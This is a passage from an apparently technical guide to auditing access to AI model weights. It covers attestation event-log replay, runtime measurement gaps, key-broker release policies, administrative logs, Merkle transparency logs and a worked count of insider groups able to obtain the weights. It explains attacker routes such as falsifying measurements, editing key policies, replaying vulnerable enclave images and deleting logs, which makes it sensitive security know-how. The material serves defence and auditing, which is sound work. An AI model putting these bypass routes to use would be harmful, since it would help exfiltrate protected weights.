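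*RFC 9683*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, describes the procedure for routers and other network equipment. By convention, most even-numbered registers hold measurements of code, and the odd-numbered ones hold measurements of the matching configuration. The guide also suggests measuring credentials such as public keys. This helps in an access audit because the list of keys that can log in to a machine is a file, and measured software can hash it like any other.

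Each stage records the next one's hash before running it, so a malicious kernel cannot keep its own hash out of the record. No earlier stage checks the first one, so the auditor has to assume that the first measurement is correct. If someone subverts the code that takes that measurement, the later ones are unreliable too.

In a confidential VM, the processor vendor's components take the first measurement, and the host's administrators cannot interfere with it. On a TDX machine, the VM's firmware then measures the kernel, so the auditor has to check the firmware's own measurement against its reference value before trusting the kernel measurement.

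### Replaying the event log

A register has room for only one hash, so the TPM combines each new measurement with the value already there, as TDX's runtime registers do:

R_new = H( R_old ‖ H(event) ).

An event is anything the software measures, such as a program or a configuration file. Take three events: the boot loader A, the kernel B and the serving program C. The register starts at R₀, which is all zeros, and ends at R₃:

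R₁ = H( R₀ ‖ H(A) )
R₂ = H( R₁ ‖ H(B) )
R₃ = H( R₂ ‖ H(C) )

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses two-digit hashes for the three events: 12, 45 and 83. Each update multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the new hash and keeps the last two digits. The register goes from 0 to 12, then to 29 (7 × 12 + 45 = 129), then to 86 (7 × 29 + 83 = 286). If the first two events were swapped, it would end at 72, and without the kernel's hash (45), it would end at 67.

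The final value doesn't reveal which events produced it, so the machine also keeps an event log with the hash of each event and a short description. The log has no signature of its own. The auditor checks it against the register:

1. The auditor sends a nonce. The machine returns the log and a quote, which is a signed statement of the register's value and the nonce.
2. The auditor verifies the signature and the nonce.
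3. Starting from zero, the auditor applies the rule to each hash in the log and gets 12, 29 and 86.
4. The auditor compares the result with the signed value. If both are 86, the log matches what the software sent to the register, in the same order.
5. The auditor compares each hash in the log with the reference values.

Suppose an administrator later runs a copying program with the hash 30, and the kernel measures it. The register moves to 32 (7 × 86 + 30 = 632). If the administrator deletes the entry from the log, the replay gives 86, which doesn't match the signed 32. In the toy version, the administrator could return the register to 86 by adding an event with the hash 62. With SHA-256 or SHA-384, nobody knows how to find such an event.

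A failed replay means that the log is damaged or that someone altered it. A successful replay with an unfamiliar hash means that something unapproved ran or that the reference values are out of date. Telling these last two apart can take most of the auditor's time. The boot log of one Ubuntu machine, reproduced in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, has 136 measured events. The order of operating system events also tends to vary between boots. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that there may never be a single correct final value, in which case the auditor has to judge the entries one by one.

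### How long a launch measurement stays useful

A launch measurement shows that certain bytes were in the VM's memory when it started. That remains true however long the VM runs, but the software or its settings may have changed since then. Mao and Chang (2026) point out in *PS-UIE* that a VM may later load kernel modules, start services and run new code. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) makes a similar point about drivers and applications.

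There is no fixed period after which this happens. If the image has a writable disk and a remote login, the measurement may say little about the current state after the first administrator's session. If the image accepts no commands and reads only from verified disks, it may still be informative after a month. Five kinds of change matter for access to the weights:

- **Files.** An updater can replace the serving program or one of its libraries.
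- **Settings.** An administrator can switch on a debugging interface or add an account.
- **Loaded weights.** The serving program usually reads the weights from disk after launch, and it may load a different checkpoint later.
- **Administrator sessions.** An engineer who logs in as root can copy the weights from memory without changing any file.
- **Memory contents.** An attacker who exploits a bug can change what a running program does while its file on disk stays the same.

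Hashes can reveal the first three if trusted software computes them. They are much less useful for the last two, because the login program and the exploited program may both be on the approved list.

The layer beneath the VM can also change. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a host that supports it can update the TDX Module without restarting. The auditor can detect a change in its security version by requesting a new report. Recent SEV-SNP reports list the protections active at launch separately from those active at the time of the report.

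### Who takes the measurements after launch

Several technologies can record changes made after launch. In most of them, one component keeps the record and another decides what to put in it, so the auditor needs to trust both.

| Source of evidence | What it can record | Software that takes the measurement | Where the record is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX runtime registers | Anything that software in the VM submits | The VM's firmware, kernel or applications | Intel's TDX Module |
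| Virtual TPM for SEV-SNP | Anything that software in the VM submits | The VM's firmware, kernel or applications | A protected service inside the VM |
| Extendable Nitro registers | Anything that the enclave's application submits | The application itself | Amazon's Nitro system |
| Linux file-integrity measurement | Files that programs run or read, as a policy specifies | The VM's kernel | A TPM register and a log |
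| PS-UIE | Programs and shared libraries, before they run | A monitor with higher privileges than the kernel | A virtual TPM and a protected log |
| Repeated attestation | Nothing by itself; it retrieves the current values | Whichever software above fed the registers | The auditor's own files |

According to the Linux kernel documentation, software inside the VM can submit any 48 bytes, the length of a SHA-384 hash, to TDX's four runtime registers. The TDX Module doesn't check where the bytes came from, so a root user could run a modified serving program and submit the hash of the approved one. That user couldn't remove earlier entries, so the record is reliable up to the point where someone untrustworthy took control of the VM.

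**A virtual TPM for SEV-SNP.** The measurement in a SEV-SNP report is the launch digest, which does not change while the VM runs. A virtual TPM, software that behaves like the chip, can hold later measurements. If the host ran it, the operator could falsify them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes designs that avoid this by putting the virtual TPM inside the confidential VM. One of them is COCONUT-SVSM, a small service module that runs at SEV-SNP's highest privilege level, where the guest kernel cannot access it.

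The auditor has to confirm that the virtual TPM's signing key belongs to this module. Asad and colleagues explain that the module erases the key that the kernel would need to request a report at the highest level. If the module puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in a report at that level, the auditor can trust quotes signed with the virtual TPM's key. But the kernel and the applications determine most of what the virtual TPM records.

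The first 16 registers of a Nitro enclave are locked from boot. Rust Digger, an index of software packages, lists ExtendPCR and LockPCR among the requests an enclave can send to the Nitro module. An application could hash the weights as it loads them, add the hash to an unlocked register and lock that register against further changes. The attestation document would then contain the hash, but the auditor would have to review the application's code to know that it loaded the same weights it hashed.

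**File-integrity measurement.** Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as programs run or read them. *PDRIMA* (2025) explains that IMA adds each hash to a log and can extend a TPM register with it. IMA can also compare files with approved values on the machine itself. A policy selects files by type, path, owner and operation, so the auditor needs to review the policy too. If the policy covers only programs, someone can edit a configuration file without leaving a log entry.

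IMA runs in the kernel, and Mao and Chang object that its results are unreliable once an attacker has compromised that kernel. Keylime, an open-source system, collects IMA logs and TPM quotes from many machines and raises an alert when a machine fails the check. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments with Keylime and IMA in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms. They also uncovered five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection. Policies that adapt to updates reduce these problems but still require constant online monitoring.

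PS-UIE, Mao and Chang's prototype, moves the measurement from the kernel to the service module at SEV-SNP's highest privilege level. Before a program or shared library becomes executable, the kernel sends a request to a monitor in the module. The monitor hashes the code in memory, compares it with a signed policy, and allows or refuses it. It writes the result to a log and extends a register of the virtual TPM with the log entry's hash. An auditor can replay this log like a boot log.

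The delay grows with the amount of code. With the policy enforced, a 4 KB program took 1.11 times as long to start as on an unmodified system, and a 1 MB program took 9.19 times as long. The delay may matter less on a model server than on a general-purpose machine, because a model server starts few programs once it is running.

The prototype still relies on the kernel to call the monitor every time it should, which Mao and Chang assume it does. An attacker who controls the kernel could skip the call. The monitor also covers only compiled programs and libraries. Much AI software is written in Python, and the Python interpreter reads a script as data, so an edited script could run without a new measurement of executable code.

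An auditor can repeat attestation every hour by sending a new nonce each time. With SEV-SNP alone, the launch measurement will be the same each time, but the auditor learns that the VM is still running and which firmware version is active. With TDX or a virtual TPM, each report also includes everything that software has added to the registers since the start, so the auditor can find out about a change later without having sent a nonce while it was happening.

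Restarting the VM clears this history, so between two checks an operator could stop the VM, run a different image and then start the approved one again. To detect this, the auditor can require the measured software to generate a new key pair at each start, keep the private key only in memory and include a hash of the public key in every report. A different public key would show that the VM had restarted, and the auditor could ask why. Whether the other image could have decrypted the weights would depend on the key broker.

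### Measurement completeness

Runtime evidence is also incomplete if the measurements leave out something that affects the software's behaviour. For example, a serving program that is supposed to return only the model's responses might read an environment variable, a setting it receives at startup. If the variable is set to "debug", the program opens an interface through which engineers can inspect its memory. The program file is the same either way, so if nobody hashes the variable, the report matches the reference value whether or not the engineers have access.

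Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks gaps of this kind may be the most likely way for deployment integrity to fail. The measurement has to cover feature flags, environment variables and command-line options as well as code, because an attacker who finds an omission doesn't need to break the hash function or the processor. She notes that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such omissions in its audit of WhatsApp's design.

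AWS deliberately leaves a gap in the boot measurements of NitroTPM, its virtual TPM for ordinary servers. PCR0 and PCR1 would normally measure the initial boot code, which AWS controls. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, these two registers always hold constant values so that AWS can update the code safely. An auditor therefore can't use them to determine which version of that code ran.

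A developer can make the measurement cover settings in several ways. On SEV-SNP, the developer can put either a setting or the hash of a longer configuration file on the measured kernel command line. TDX has separate 48-byte fields that can identify a configuration. In both cases, measured software has to compare the actual configuration with the recorded value and stop if they differ. Tinfoil, a company that serves models in confidential VMs, uses a small boot program for this. According to Gloria Z, the program runs first, enforces the configuration file whose hash is on the command line, and checks the reports from attached GPUs.

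The auditor can look for gaps by listing every input the software reads after it starts and identifying what checks each one. The list should include files, environment variables, responses from other servers and data from the host. If an input can change the software's behaviour and no measured code checks it, someone could use it to alter the system without changing the report.

A poorly designed hash of the weights can miss part of what defines the model. If the hashing scheme doesn't fix the order of the values, two different models could have the same hash. If the software hashes the weights before quantisation, which stores them with fewer bits to save memory, the hash doesn't determine the exact weights the server runs.

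### Modelwrap

Tinfoil (2026) introduced Modelwrap in February in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. Because a server loads the model weights only after launch, Modelwrap includes their hash in the launch measurement, along with the code that will check the weights.

The first step is a public commitment. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and puts the files on a read-only disk image. It divides the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. The tree's 32-byte root is the commitment. For a public model, anyone can repeat the process and should get the same root.

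In the second step, the operator binds the commitment to the server by putting the root on the measured kernel command line. When the serving program reads a block from the disk, a Linux feature called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result differs from the root on the command line, the program gets an error instead of the data.

In the third step, the client verifies the server's attestation report and compares the root in it with the published one. If the two match and the rest of the measured software is acceptable, the client knows which weights the server can read from that disk.

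Each 4 KB block of the tree holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so the tree adds about 1/127 of the image's size, which agrees with the 0.8% Tinfoil reports. The largest model in Tinfoil's tests, Kimi K2, takes up 554 GB, or about 135 million blocks, which a tree with 128 branches at each level can cover in four levels. Building the image took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading weights from a fast disk took about 80% longer with dm-verity's checks, but the checks don't affect speed once the weights are in GPU memory.

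Modelwrap uses dm-verity to check every read. If the server instead verified a signature on the weight files once and read them again later, a malicious hypervisor could replace the data in between. With dm-verity, the replaced blocks would fail the check. This is good evidence on one of the five access questions, who can change the weights.

Even for model identity, the evidence covers only reads from one disk, so the auditor also has to confirm that the serving program doesn't fetch more weights from elsewhere or alter the model after loading it. If the model is private, outsiders can't recompute the root, so they can see whether it changes but not which model it represents. A trusted evaluator could compute the root for the checkpoint it tested, and a match would then show the auditor that the server had loaded that checkpoint.

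Modelwrap proves nothing about who can read the weights. Its simplest use is with public models, which anyone can download. If the model is private, an engineer with root access to the VM can copy the weights while every block passes its check. Tinfoil says a customer can keep a model private from Tinfoil by encrypting the disk and giving the key only to the attested VM. Secrecy then depends on who controls that key and what the VM's software lets people do.

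### Whether runtime attestation closes the gap

Even with extendable registers and a fresh nonce every few minutes, an auditor can miss access to the weights. Suppose the approved serving program has a bug that makes it return private memory in response to a malformed request. An attacker could send that request thousands of times and collect the weights without changing any file or setting or starting a new program. Every fresh report would still show, correctly, that the approved code is loaded.

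Detecting this kind of attack would require evidence about what the program does in memory as it runs. *RFC 9683* excludes such continuous attestation because it would considerably expand the problem.

Runtime evidence is more useful when an attack requires new code. IMA could record the new program, and PS-UIE could refuse to run it. But if the attacker first takes over the kernel through a bug, the kernel can stop sending measurements or send false ones. The registers preserve the measurements recorded before then and may look normal afterwards.

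An authorised engineer's session has a similar effect, because the login program and the shell are approved files. A developer could have the login program extend a register before it opens each session. The auditor would then know how many sessions took place and perhaps whose keys opened them, but would need other records to find out what the engineers did.

The best way to address these problems is to leave less in the VM that can change. Gloria Z describes a minimal image with only the kernel, the program that starts the other software, and the application. It has no shell, SSH (remote login) or package manager. The kernel can also use dm-verity to check the main file system against a fixed root hash, as Modelwrap does for weights. To update the software, the developer must build a new image and start a new VM, which will have a different launch measurement. An auditor who compares measurements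 over time can therefore see each update.

The launch measurement is far more informative about the following weeks if the image has no way to log in, install software or change settings. An auditor who has reviewed such an image can rule out ordinary administrator access for as long as the VM runs. This setup is less convenient for engineers, who can't log in to diagnose a fault and have to reproduce it elsewhere or rely on exported logs. A reviewer has to make sure that those logs can't contain weights. Security fixes also require a restart.

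A minimal image also has fewer places for bugs, but it can still have some. Gloria Z notes that the GPU driver still needs a kernel, and a kernel exploit could disable protections such as dm-verity while the VM runs. The serving program may also have flaws. If it can load plug-ins or run code sent in a request, the developer still has a way to update what runs in the VM, even without a shell. The auditor can say that no one has an approved way to read the weights through the VM, but should also list the remaining code where a flaw could allow unapproved access.

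Training is harder to lock down than serving. Researchers often change the code and settings between runs, and the weights change at every step, so a root hash fixed at launch cannot cover the trained weights. Measured training software would have to hash each checkpoint as it is written and link that hash to the code and data that produced the checkpoint. Research prototypes such as PAL*M address this problem.

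## Records of key release and administrative access

A TEE needs the key that decrypts the weights before it can serve or train a model. In most designs the key comes from a key broker on another machine, and the broker's administrators may be able to get the weights without an account on any serving machine. To identify these administrators, the auditor needs the key-release policy and its history, the broker's log of releases, and records of what administrators did to the accounts and machines around the broker.

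### How a key release works

Developers usually encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a second key that stays in the broker. Engineers call this envelope encryption, and they call the encrypted data key a wrapped key. Write K for the data key, B for the broker's key and Enc(k, x) for x encrypted with k. The developer can then keep two items in ordinary storage:

Enc(K, weights) and Enc(B, K).

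Neither is of any use without B. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for getting K into the TEE, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The serving software starts inside the TEE and generates a temporary key pair. The private key never leaves the TEE's memory. Call the public key T.
2. The software fetches the encrypted weights and the wrapped key, and opens an encrypted connection to the broker. The connection runs through programs on the host, which handle only ciphertext.
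3. The software sends the broker the wrapped key and an attestation report that includes T.
4. The broker verifies the report and compares its contents with the key-release policy.
5. If the report meets the policy, the broker uses B to recover K and sends back Enc(T, K).
6. The software recovers K with its temporary private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The broker encrypts K with the public key in the report, so only the TEE that produced the report can decrypt the reply. A host administrator therefore cannot obtain K by sending the broker a copy of a valid report from another machine.

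Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the broker validates the signature incorrectly in step 4, an attacker could substitute a malicious image and still receive the key. The broker must also refuse any TEE in debug mode, because the host's administrators could read K there.

One recommendation is to log every use of the key broker to decrypt weights. If the broker stores the full attestation report, the version of the policy it applied and the time, rather than just "attestation passed", an auditor can repeat the check and see whether the broker should have released the key. For especially risky models, the developer can also keep the broker offline and connect it only when a server needs the key, which leaves less time for anyone to misuse the broker.

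### Why policy editors can obtain the weights

With a broker, anyone the policy authorises can decrypt the weights without knowing the key. This keeps keys off engineers' machines, but it makes permission to edit the policy about as sensitive as the key itself.

A simple policy might have the broker release K if the measurement is on a list of approved values, the debug setting is off and the firmware is recent enough. Someone who can edit the policy can get the weights by adding a rule that lets their own account decrypt without attestation, approving the measurement of an image that has a remote login, or lowering the firmware requirement to a version with a known flaw.

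Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them, edits the policy to grant themselves decryption access, and decrypts the weights. To read the weights, a policy editor also needs the encrypted file. But developers can store weights under weaker controls once they are encrypted, so the auditor should assume that policy editors can get the file unless the storage permissions show otherwise.

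People other than the named editors can also control key release. Someone who can assign roles can make themselves an editor, and an administrator of the staff directory may be able to reset an editor's password and log in as them. If the policy accepts any signed image, whoever controls the signing key also has this control. Outsiders can gain it by stealing an editor's credentials or recruiting an editor.

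In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider decides which measurements to approve, and a separate key-release authority manages the reference values, the verifier's policy and the broker's configuration. By default, the authority doesn't administer the servers, and the people who run the servers don't get the keys. But if the same team at the developer approves the measurements and configures the broker, this separation doesn't restrain that team.

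### Where the key broker runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the broker. The choice largely determines who can decrypt the weights.

| Placement | Who could decrypt the weights | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Policy editors in the developer's cloud account; the provider itself | Often has built-in support for checking TEE reports | The developer has to trust the provider |
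| A machine the developer owns | Policy editors and administrators of that machine | The provider has no control over the broker | The developer has to build a secure broker and protect its connection to the TEE |
| Inside the TEE that serves the model | The software in the TEE, and anyone who can change that software or holds a backup of the key | The key never leaves the TEE | The key has to survive restarts |

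The cloud service is the most convenient choice, but the provider can access it over the network and in the data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a provider could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights, so a developer that uses this service cannot claim that its cloud provider has no access.

They write that moving the broker to the developer's own machine eliminates the risk that an attacker will edit the policy. That is true of an attacker who has taken over the cloud account, but the developer's own administrators can still change the policy and may now be able to copy B from the machine's memory. A good commercial key service never reveals its keys, even to the customer's administrators, whereas a broker that the developer built in a hurry might. Moving the broker could therefore weaken a claim that no employee can read the weights.

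Some cloud companies now sell versions of this arrangement. Corvex (2026) announced a product in which the model's builder keeps the keys and releases them only after checking the server's attestation. CoreWeave lets customers encrypt stored data with keys from their own key manager. Both companies describe these products as ways to prevent the infrastructure provider from accessing the keys, but an auditor could not use either description to rule out access by the customer's own staff.

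If the key broker runs inside the TEE, there is no key-release policy for an outside administrator to edit. For SL4 and SL5, RAND requires that the key never leave the TEE, which effectively means the broker has to run there. This is hard to build because some VM-based TEEs have neither persistent storage nor a confidential source of random numbers that gives the same output after a restart. A developer could keep the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down, but a power failure would destroy the key. If the developer keeps a backup, the auditor has to find out who can use it. The auditor also needs to know how the developer updates the software in the TEE, since a new version has to get the key.

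Another option is to let outsiders control the policy. Polygon, a company that provides infrastructure for digital currencies, says that independent organisations operate the key policies for its customers' wallets, so neither Polygon nor its administrators can use a customer's key on their own. This is Polygon's own claim, and it concerns secrets much smaller than model weights. An AI developer could still give an outside organisation a veto over policy edits, as long as someone there was always available to approve urgent security fixes.

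None of these placements affects copies that someone made before the developer encrypted the weights.

### Withdrawing approval from old software

A key-release policy can become unsafe without anyone editing it. Suppose a developer approves version 1 of its serving image, finds a bug that lets an attacker run code inside it, and moves every server to version 2. If version 1 is still on the approved list, an attacker with access to suitable hardware can start it again. The attestation report will be genuine, the measurement will match, and the broker will send the key to software the attacker knows how to break into. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

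The auditor can compare the list of accepted measurements with the images in use and ask about any extra entry. Each image needs a review for as long as the broker accepts it, even if no server has run it for a year. Old images are harder to exclude when the policy accepts signed images, because their signatures remain valid. The developer has to block the old measurement, require a minimum version number, or replace the signing key.

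Withdrawing approval also doesn't take the key back from a VM that already has it. The developer has to shut that VM down or design the software to lose the key unless the broker renews its permission.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest, a specification from the confidential computing company OPAQUE, includes such a renewal rule. OPAQUE intends it for developers whose models run on a customer's servers. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the company released it as a developer preview, with a Python library and 91 public test cases.

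*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique and published by the Agentic AI Foundation in September 2026, describes a manifest file that identifies a model's weights and contains the policy for releasing their key, including the approved measurements and the kinds of hardware evidence required. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. The broker stores the identity of the manifest it must enforce. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a different manifest, validly signed with other keys, for the broker to apply.

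Each key release is tied to a single launch of the serving software. The software requests a single-use challenge from the broker, then produces an attestation report that covers the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary public key, with GPU evidence if the policy requires it. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, using the challenge to reject old reports. It then encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it, which makes a relayed report useless to anyone else.

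After the key is released, the software has to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the authorisation lapses, the specification requires the software to stop serving and erase the key. Siddique cautions that the reference code can record a lapse, but that this record alone doesn't prove a production system wiped its memory.

The 91 test cases cover manifest signatures, release rules, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. They form four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases. Siddique reports that the reference software passed all of them, and describes this as a self-test, not independent certification.

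The public demonstration runs the broker and the serving software in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, according to Help Net Security. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, reporting that the measurement was not on the accepted list. This shows that the policy logic responds correctly to those two inputs. The demonstration includes no TEE or model, so it can't show whether real hardware would keep the key secret. The test suite also uses made-up certificate roots and skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

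OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at two cloud providers. An auditor would need to repeat that test on the developer's servers. Even then, the broker could not distinguish a report signed by a genuine processor from one signed with a key an attacker had extracted from the hardware.

The two signatures are useful in an audit if the builder and the custodian are independent, because both must then agree to any change in the approved measurements. If one company is both builder and custodian, the auditor has to check whether different people hold the two signing keys. The auditor should also find out who can make the broker accept a new manifest. If the signers approve an image with a function that exports the weights, the broker will release the key to that image.

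### What an administrative log should record

The policy shows who can obtain the weights today. To find out what people did last month, the auditor needs logs of administrative actions. A useful entry identifies a person, an action, an object, an approval and a time. An invented entry might read:

*3 June, 14:02 UTC. Ana Ruiz added measurement 7f3a… to the release policy for key model-12. Approved by Ben Cole, 13:55 UTC, change request 418.*

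Each part of a log entry can be recorded badly. If five engineers share an account called "admin", the auditor can't tell from the log which of them made a change. The same problem arises when an automated tool makes the change, unless another record shows who started the tool. "Edited policy" is too vague a description, because the auditor needs the text before and after the change. The approval should refer to that exact text, for example by its hash, or an administrator could show the approver one edit and make another. The time should come from a clock that the administrator can't set, so that the auditor can match entries from different systems. The log should also include refused attempts, since they show that a rule was working and that someone tried to do what it forbids.

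Banerjee and Aarne want similar records for putting a new model into service. The log should document who approved the deployment, what tests preceded it and how the model was meant to behave. They would require authorisation from several people for each deployment and an independent check that the deployed weights match the approved checkpoint. These records help the auditor determine who can change the weights.

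General audit guidance is less specific. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to check for policies on matters such as audit logging in machine learning pipelines, and for staff training on logging tools. A developer could pass both checks with logs that don't identify who took an action. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is a more detailed starting point. It proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from the US government's catalogue of security controls and expects that developers can introduce them within six to 12 months.

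The auditor should also ask who can switch off logging. If the policy editors control the account that stores the logs, one of them could stop logging, copy the weights and restart logging. Sending each entry immediately to a system outside their control makes this much harder to hide, because that system will already have the entry showing that logging was switched off.

### Control-plane actions and guest logins

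Administrators can affect a VM from inside through a guest login, such as an SSH session, or from outside through the control plane. The control plane is the set of interfaces that cloud customers and providers use to create, copy, reconfigure and shut down machines, and to change the permissions around them.

The VM's operating system records guest logins, while the cloud platform records control-plane actions. A root user may be able to erase the login records unless the VM has already sent them elsewhere. The VM may have no trace of control-plane actions, because an engineer can change the key-release policy, for example, without logging in to the VM. An auditor who received only the VM's login records could therefore find no sessions for a year and wrongly conclude that nobody had exercised any administrative power.

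For a minimal image with no remote login, the control-plane log is the more important of the two. It should show every new VM, copied disk, permission change, and change to the image or startup settings. Some of these actions are harmless alone. A copied disk contains only encrypted weights, and a second VM started from the approved image receives the key but doesn't give anyone a login. They become dangerous when combined with a policy edit, so the auditor has to read the control-plane log alongside the broker's.

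Cloud platforms often log changes to settings by default but log individual reads only if the customer turns that on. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the developer turned on logging for reads of the weight files and uses of the key, and find out when. Microsoft says that for one of its own key management services it records control-plane operations, events in the host's operating system and network traffic. An action hidden from one of these records may still appear in another.

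### Emergency access and access by the cloud provider

Most organisations have a way to bypass their normal approvals in an emergency, often called break-glass access. If the broker's policy becomes corrupted at night and the model goes offline, an engineer on duty may need to repair the policy before a second approver is available. The emergency account usually has broad permissions, so anyone who can use it without a second approver can probably obtain the weights.

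An auditor can accept emergency access if its use is rare and easy to notice. The credentials should expire after a few hours, each use should immediately alert people outside the team, and someone should later compare what the engineer did with the reason given. Splitting the credentials between two people prevents either from using them alone, but it slows repairs. For the most sensitive models, the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for dual authorisation of critical operations and for two-person integrity, the rule that nobody works alone, in areas that hold protected information.

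When a developer rents its machines, the cloud provider's staff are another group of administrators. Some providers, such as AWS with Nitro, say their systems give staff no means of access. Others let the customer see or control the access. Google's Access Transparency gives customers log entries for actions that Google's staff take on their content, with a reason for each. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox asks the customer to approve or reject a support engineer's request to access their data, although Microsoft exempts certain emergencies and legal demands. CoreWeave announced a similar product, in which the customer authorises access for a defined need and the access ends when the work is done.

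The provider sends these records to its customer, which here is the developer. An auditor who gets them from the developer as a spreadsheet can't tell whether someone removed a row, so read access to the provider's own system is better. The records also depend on the provider to log its staff's actions honestly and completely. They don't cover the developer's employees, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to produce them.

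### Logs that expose deletion

An administrator who acts improperly may try to delete the log entry that records the action. A transparency log makes such a deletion detectable by arranging its entries in a Merkle tree, the same structure that condenses the hashes of many weight files into one root.

Suppose a log has four entries on Monday, with hashes h₁ to h₄. Its root is

R₄ = H( H(h₁‖h₂) ‖ H(h₃‖h₄) ).

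The auditor saves R₄, which is only 32 bytes long. By Friday the log has eight entries. The root is now

R₈ = H( R₄ ‖ N ), where N = H( H(h₅‖h₆) ‖ H(h₇‖h₈) ).

The operator sends the auditor R₈, the root hash of Friday's eight-entry tree, and N, the hash of the tree's right half. The auditor combines N with R₄, the saved root hash of Monday's four entries, then hashes them and compares the result with R₈. If they match, Monday's four entries are all still there, unaltered and in the same order. If an administrator had deleted entry 3 on Wednesday, the left half of Friday's tree would no longer hash to R₄, and nobody knows a practical way to find an N that would make the comparison succeed. The auditor can run this check without reading any entries, so the developer can keep them confidential until there is a reason to open one.

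The method protects only entries that were in the log when the auditor saved a root. An auditor who saves the first root in March can't detect a deletion in February. A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show the auditor the clean one. To prevent that, the operator can publish each root or send it to several organisations, which then compare what they received.

Microsoft uses a similar ledger for an AI service. In *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, it promises that everything that governs or can access users' prompts and responses will appear on a tamper-proof ledger, where external auditors can review any version. The promise concerns users' data, but a developer could record its key-release policies and serving images in the same way. Microsoft also sells a write-once ledger to customers who need a record shared among several parties.

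A Merkle tree can't reveal an action that nobody logged. If an administrator copies the data key from the broker's memory, the log has no entry for it, and every comparison of roots still succeeds. To narrow this gap, the developer can write the broker's software so that it adds an entry to the log before it releases a key, and run that software in a TEE so that the auditor can check its measurement. An unlogged release would then require a flaw in the software or a copy of the key from elsewhere.

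The auditor can also compare records from different systems. Suppose the cloud platform's log shows that the developer started 40 serving VMs in June, and each should have requested the key once. If the broker's log shows 41 releases, one release went to a machine the auditor can't account for. If it shows 39, one VM may have failed to start, or it may have received the key by a route that bypasses the broker's log.

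### An invented example: counting who could obtain the weights

A hypothetical company serves a model from attested VMs with no remote login and keeps the data key in a broker. Any one of four policy administrators can edit the key-release policy alone. Three other employees are release signers. The broker accepts any serving image that two of them have signed, so two signers together could approve an image that sends out the weights. All seven employees can download the encrypted weights.

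Call a group minimal if its members can together obtain the weights but would fail if any one of them dropped out. Each administrator is a minimal group alone, which makes four. The three signers, P, Q and R, form three pairs: PQ, PR and QR. The total is

4 + 3 = 7 minimal groups,

and four of them are single people. An auditor could not accept a claim that no employee can obtain the weights alone.

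The company then requires two administrators to approve each policy edit. Four people form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs, so the total becomes

6 + 3 = 9 minimal groups,

and none is a single person. The number of groups has gone up although the company is safer, so the auditor should report the size of the smallest group as well as the count. The improvement is easier to see among pairs of employees. Seven people form 21 pairs. Before the change, every pair could obtain the weights, because it contained either an administrator or two signers. Afterwards only nine pairs can. The other 12 consist of one administrator and one signer, and neither has a partner for the approval they need.

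The result is only as good as the assumptions behind it, and the auditor can check each one against a setting and a log.

| Assumption | Settings to inspect | Logs to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Only four people can edit the policy | Everyone with an editing role, including roles inherited from the wider cloud account, and everyone who can grant such a role | Role changes since the company created the key |
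| Every edit needs two administrators | A threshold of two, a ban on approving one's own edit, and the same rule for changing the threshold | Each edit with its proposer and approver; refused attempts |
| A new image needs two signers | The signature threshold in the broker, and where each signing key is stored | Every signed image and who signed it |
| The seven accounts belong to seven people | Staff records for each account; no shared credentials | Logins by account and device |
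| Nobody can bypass the approvals | Emergency accounts and their powers | Every use of those accounts |
| Nobody can take the key from the broker directly | The broker's administrators, its backups and any export function | Administrator sessions, backups and exports |

One overlooked permission can change the list of minimal groups. Suppose the owner of the company's cloud account, an eighth person, can switch off the approval rule and then edit the policy. There are now ten minimal groups, including the owner alone. If each of the four administrators could switch off the rule, the minimal groups would again be the original seven. An administrator with two accounts could also propose an edit from one and approve it from the other.

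The auditor can test the rule as well as read it. One administrator tries to change the policy alone on a test key with the same settings while the auditor watches. The broker should refuse, and the log should show the attempt and the administrator's name.

Current settings don't show who had access in the past. If the company introduced two-person approval in June, the settings in July will show nine groups that can obtain the weights and no single person who can. But in May any administrator could have obtained the weights alone, and a copy made then would still work. To rule out such a copy, the auditor needs records of all policy edits and key releases since the company created the key.

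## Independent reviews of code, builds and operator claims

In the invented example, the count of who could obtain the weights assumes that the images approved so far keep the weights inside the VM. An auditor can't confirm this from attestation reports or the broker's log, because a measurement identifies software but doesn't describe what it does. Someone has to read the code and confirm that the approved images were built from it.

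### From source code to attestation report

To connect a code review to a running server, the auditor needs an unbroken chain:

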